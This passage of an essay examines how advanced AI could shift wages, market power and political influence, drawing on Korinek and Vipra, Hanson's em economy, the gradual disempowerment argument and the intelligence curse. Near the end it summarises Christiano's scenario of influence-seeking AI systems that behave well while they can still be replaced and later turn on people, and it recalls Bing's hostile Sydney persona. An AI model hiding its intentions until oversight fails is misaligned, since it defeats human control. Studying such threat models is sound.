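He objects that workers would end up paying the tax. Savers who insist on a 4 per cent return after a 20 per cent tax need 5 per cent before it, so they build fewer machines until returns rise. Wages fall in the meantime because workers have less equipment. A global tax stops savers from moving their money abroad, but they can still spend it instead of investing it.

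However, the fast depreciation he stresses makes this less serious. If a machine loses 30 per cent of its value each year, a tax only on profit after depreciation raises its yearly cost from 34 to 35 per cent of its price, which would discourage a little investment. A tax on all the machine's earnings, with no deduction for depreciation, would discourage far more. Governments could also tax consumption or land, as the economist Basil Halperin pointed out in response to the essay.

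### Why AI markets might concentrate

Ownership of AI companies would matter less if competition forced them to pass most of the gains on to customers. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) found that some forces strengthen this kind of competition and others weaken it.

A model costs a great deal to train and little to run. If training costs $10 billion, a company with a billion customers has to recover $10 from each, while one with 100 million has to recover $100. The larger company can charge less, which attracts more customers and spreads the cost further. It can also use one model for law, medicine and programming, while a specialized company has to recover its costs from one field. Companies that own search engines or social networks have data that newcomers can't get, and good researchers prefer employers with plenty of chips.

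The market nevertheless became more competitive while Korinek and Vipra were writing about it. In their first draft, from September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, sixteen companies had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking. Elon Musk's xAI had gone from nothing to third place in 17 months. OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92 per cent, and prices across the industry barely covered the cost of running the models.

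Short leads have remained normal since then, but entry has become much more expensive. Spending on compute for the largest training runs had been tripling every year, and Korinek and Vipra noted that simple extrapolation led to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. Very few companies could pay for one. Even fierce competition among AI companies doesn't guarantee low prices if they all depend on the same supplier. By one estimate from early 2024, Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, which meant that much of the profit AI companies lost to competition went to Nvidia rather than to their customers.

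Korinek and Vipra also point out that if AI could do any mental work, the market for AI models would in effect be the whole economy. Competition law would then help decide who held political power. A regulator who treats a merger of two AI companies like a merger of two supermarket chains could miss most of its consequences.

### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Wages can collapse even if no company has any market power. Robin Hanson worked out an extreme case in *The Age of Em* (2016). An em, short for emulation, is a copy of a particular person's brain that runs on a computer and thinks and behaves as that person would. Because an em is software, its owner can copy it along with all its skills.

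Suppose firms pay engineers $50 an hour, and running an engineer's brain emulation, or em, costs $1 an hour in hardware, electricity and cooling. Anyone who makes another copy gains $49 an hour, so people keep making copies until the wage is close to $1. Total pay can still rise, because a thousand engineers at $50 earn $50,000 an hour, while a million ems at $1 earn $1 million. Hanson expected this rapid copying to make the economy start doubling every month or so.

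He called the resulting wage subsistence because it only just covers the cost of staying in existence. An em earning it would work long hours and have no savings to fall back on, but need not go hungry or live in squalor, since a pleasant virtual home costs almost nothing. Most ems would be copies of perhaps a thousand or fewer exceptionally productive people, because employers would have no reason to copy anyone else.

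Ordinary humans couldn't live on an em's wage, so they would have to rely on shares, land or pensions, which might grow nearly as fast as the economy. A modest investment could become a fortune within a couple of years, but someone who began with nothing would depend on charity or the state.

This economy depends on several assumptions. Engineers must learn to scan and run brains before another kind of AI makes ems unnecessary, and they now look unlikely to do so. Ems must be cheap to run. At least a few very able people must agree to be copied, and the copies must keep working for very low pay. Finally, copying must be impossible to limit. One country could pass a minimum wage for ems, but a neighbour without one would soon have a much larger economy.

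Only the first of those assumptions is specific to brains. The argument about wages applies to any AI that can replace a person and is cheap to copy. Hanson is more pessimistic than Restrepo about pay because he expects factories to keep making the hardware cheaper, which lowers the ceiling on wages. In Restrepo's model, an extra unit of compute always produces something of value, so the ceiling stops falling. The disagreement matters more to humans than to ems, because humans need food and housing whatever the price of chips.

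### When governments and firms stop needing people

Restrepo ends by observing that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in the future he describes, our work would not be missed. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what that would do to politics, and argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI plotting to take over.

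People influence institutions openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because institutions can't work without them. A café sells coffee to people who can pay for it, and most of them can pay because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output, and pay for labour has been about 60 per cent of output for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this second kind of influence because nobody has seen a society without it.

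Competition would gradually move money and decisions away from people, even if each manager's choice is sensible. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments can act faster than one whose managers approve every decision, so the cautious firm loses business. Employers also have a reason to replace workers with AI, because they pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but not for AI.

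States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gave even unpleasant rulers a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content, and Kulveit and colleagues think it helped to turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. A government that collects its taxes from AI companies and replaces its officials and soldiers with machines has less reason to care what the public wants. (It would also be an easier government for a few people to seize.)

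They extend the argument to culture. The spread of harmful ideologies has been limited because a belief that destroys its followers runs out of people to spread it. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief whatever happened to its human followers. A small early example is Sydney, an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

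Losses in one area make losses in others harder to reverse. A company that saves money by replacing staff with AI can spend some of it on lobbying against limits on the practice. Voters who might object get their news from AI run by a similar company.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on dividends or benefits but have little say over where the economy goes. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Restrepo's reassuring proof about wages fails in this second case.

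Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series that compares AI to oil. Governments that rely on oil revenue often neglect schools and ignore their citizens, since their income doesn't depend on either. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies the same incentives. They think firms will first stop hiring juniors, much as the Stanford payroll study describes, and then replace people further and further up the hierarchy. They want AI that makes individuals more productive, ways to defend against AI catastrophes without central control, and stronger democratic institutions before workers lose their leverage.

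The comparison with oil states is more useful because they differ a good deal. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it put the revenue into a public fund. Several Gulf monarchies pay their citizens generously and allow them little political power, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways a gradual transition could go wrong. In the first, AI becomes very good at pursuing goals that people can measure. A police force can use it to reduce reported crime, for instance, but discouraging reports may work better than preventing crimes. A company can use it to raise profits, and a politician can use it to win approval. At first people notice the worst abuses and fix the measures. As the systems become more complicated, people can no longer tell whether life is improving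 or only the figures are.

In Christiano's second story, training produces some systems that seek influence because doing so helps them score well. They behave well while people can still replace them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack disrupts society, many automated systems fail or turn on people at the same time, and nobody can regain control. This resembles Yudkowsky's fear of a system that hides its intentions, but it does not require a single AI to have quickly pulled ahead of the rest.

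### Could owners and voters keep control?

One objection is that people can direct work they don't do themselves. Shareholders already own companies whose business they barely understand. If AI systems obey their owners, production will still serve human wishes, at least the owners'. This is a good answer to the idea that the economy would serve nobody, but it offers little to the many people who own nothing. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that owners could supervise AI's work, given its scale and speed.

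Voting gives people power that doesn't depend on their jobs. Pensioners do little paid work, and democratic governments spend enormous sums on them, partly because they vote. I think this is the strongest evidence against the simple claim that states look after only the people they need.

But pensioners are a minority whom working people support, and most workers expect to become pensioners themselves. Nobody knows how well the arrangement would hold up if hardly anyone worked.

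Trammell and Patel discuss the argument that democracy spread because industrial workers could organise and stop production, and would therefore fade once production no longer needed them. They reply that power can also come from the ability to cause damage, which AI may spread widely. They hope some system could leave citizens with enough of this power to demand a say but too little to bring down society. That balance would be delicate, since a capability that protects voters from a tyrant also helps terrorists.

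Redistribution would be easy to afford. If output grew tenfold, a 10 per cent tax would raise as much as the whole economy produces today. Trammell and Patel add that governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work. It would be harder to make sure that governments kept paying. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. A share in public compute may be harder to take away than a benefit that politicians set every year, but a government that no longer feared its citizens could confiscate either. Workers would therefore do better to bargain for such rights while employers still need their labour.

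*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. If progress stopped while people were still better at nursing, repairs or checking results, they would keep much of their leverage. Even with steady progress, people could lose leverage without losing everything, because laws and habits can outlast the conditions that produced them, and the officials who replace their staff with AI have families who would have to live with the result. Kulveit and colleagues have a stronger case that people would become easier to ignore than that institutions would then let them starve.

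### The two worlds compared

Without a hard takeoff, taxes, unions, elections and competition law still matter, whereas in a hard takeoff led by one system, almost everything depends on the goals of that system or its owner.

| | Hard takeoff led by one system | Growth shared among many AI users |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has bargaining power** | Whoever controls the first system, or the system itself | Owners of chips, companies and land; workers until AI can replace them; voters while elections still decide who governs |
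| **Time for law to adapt** | Minutes to months, so rules have to exist beforehand | Years, though new models may still arrive faster than new laws |
| **Role of ordinary firms** | Small, once the leader can do without suppliers and customers | Large, because they decide where AI replaces people and press one another to go faster |
| **Risk of war between rivals** | Highest in a short period, when others may attack to stop the leader | Probably lower in any one year, but it lasts for decades |
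| **Chance to correct mistakes** | Almost none once the takeoff starts | Good at first, then worse as people lose the skills and power to intervene |

The risk of war is the hardest of the five to compare. Rivals who see a takeoff coming may have only weeks to choose between attacking and submitting. In the slower world they have time to build defences and negotiate, but each new weapon gives them another occasion to misjudge one another. If a hard takeoff carried a 20 per cent chance of war and the slower world a 1 per cent chance every year, the slower world would be the more dangerous one after 23 years. (Both figures are invented.)

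The main advantage of a world without a hard takeoff is the chance to correct mistakes, and people could lose it without noticing. A hospital that finds a fault in its AI this year can go back to its human staff. After fifteen years of relying on AI, it may have nobody left who can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect this loss of skills to start early, because students and employers will stop investing in skills that they think AI is about to take over. Experts could therefore become scarce before AI is good enough to replace them.
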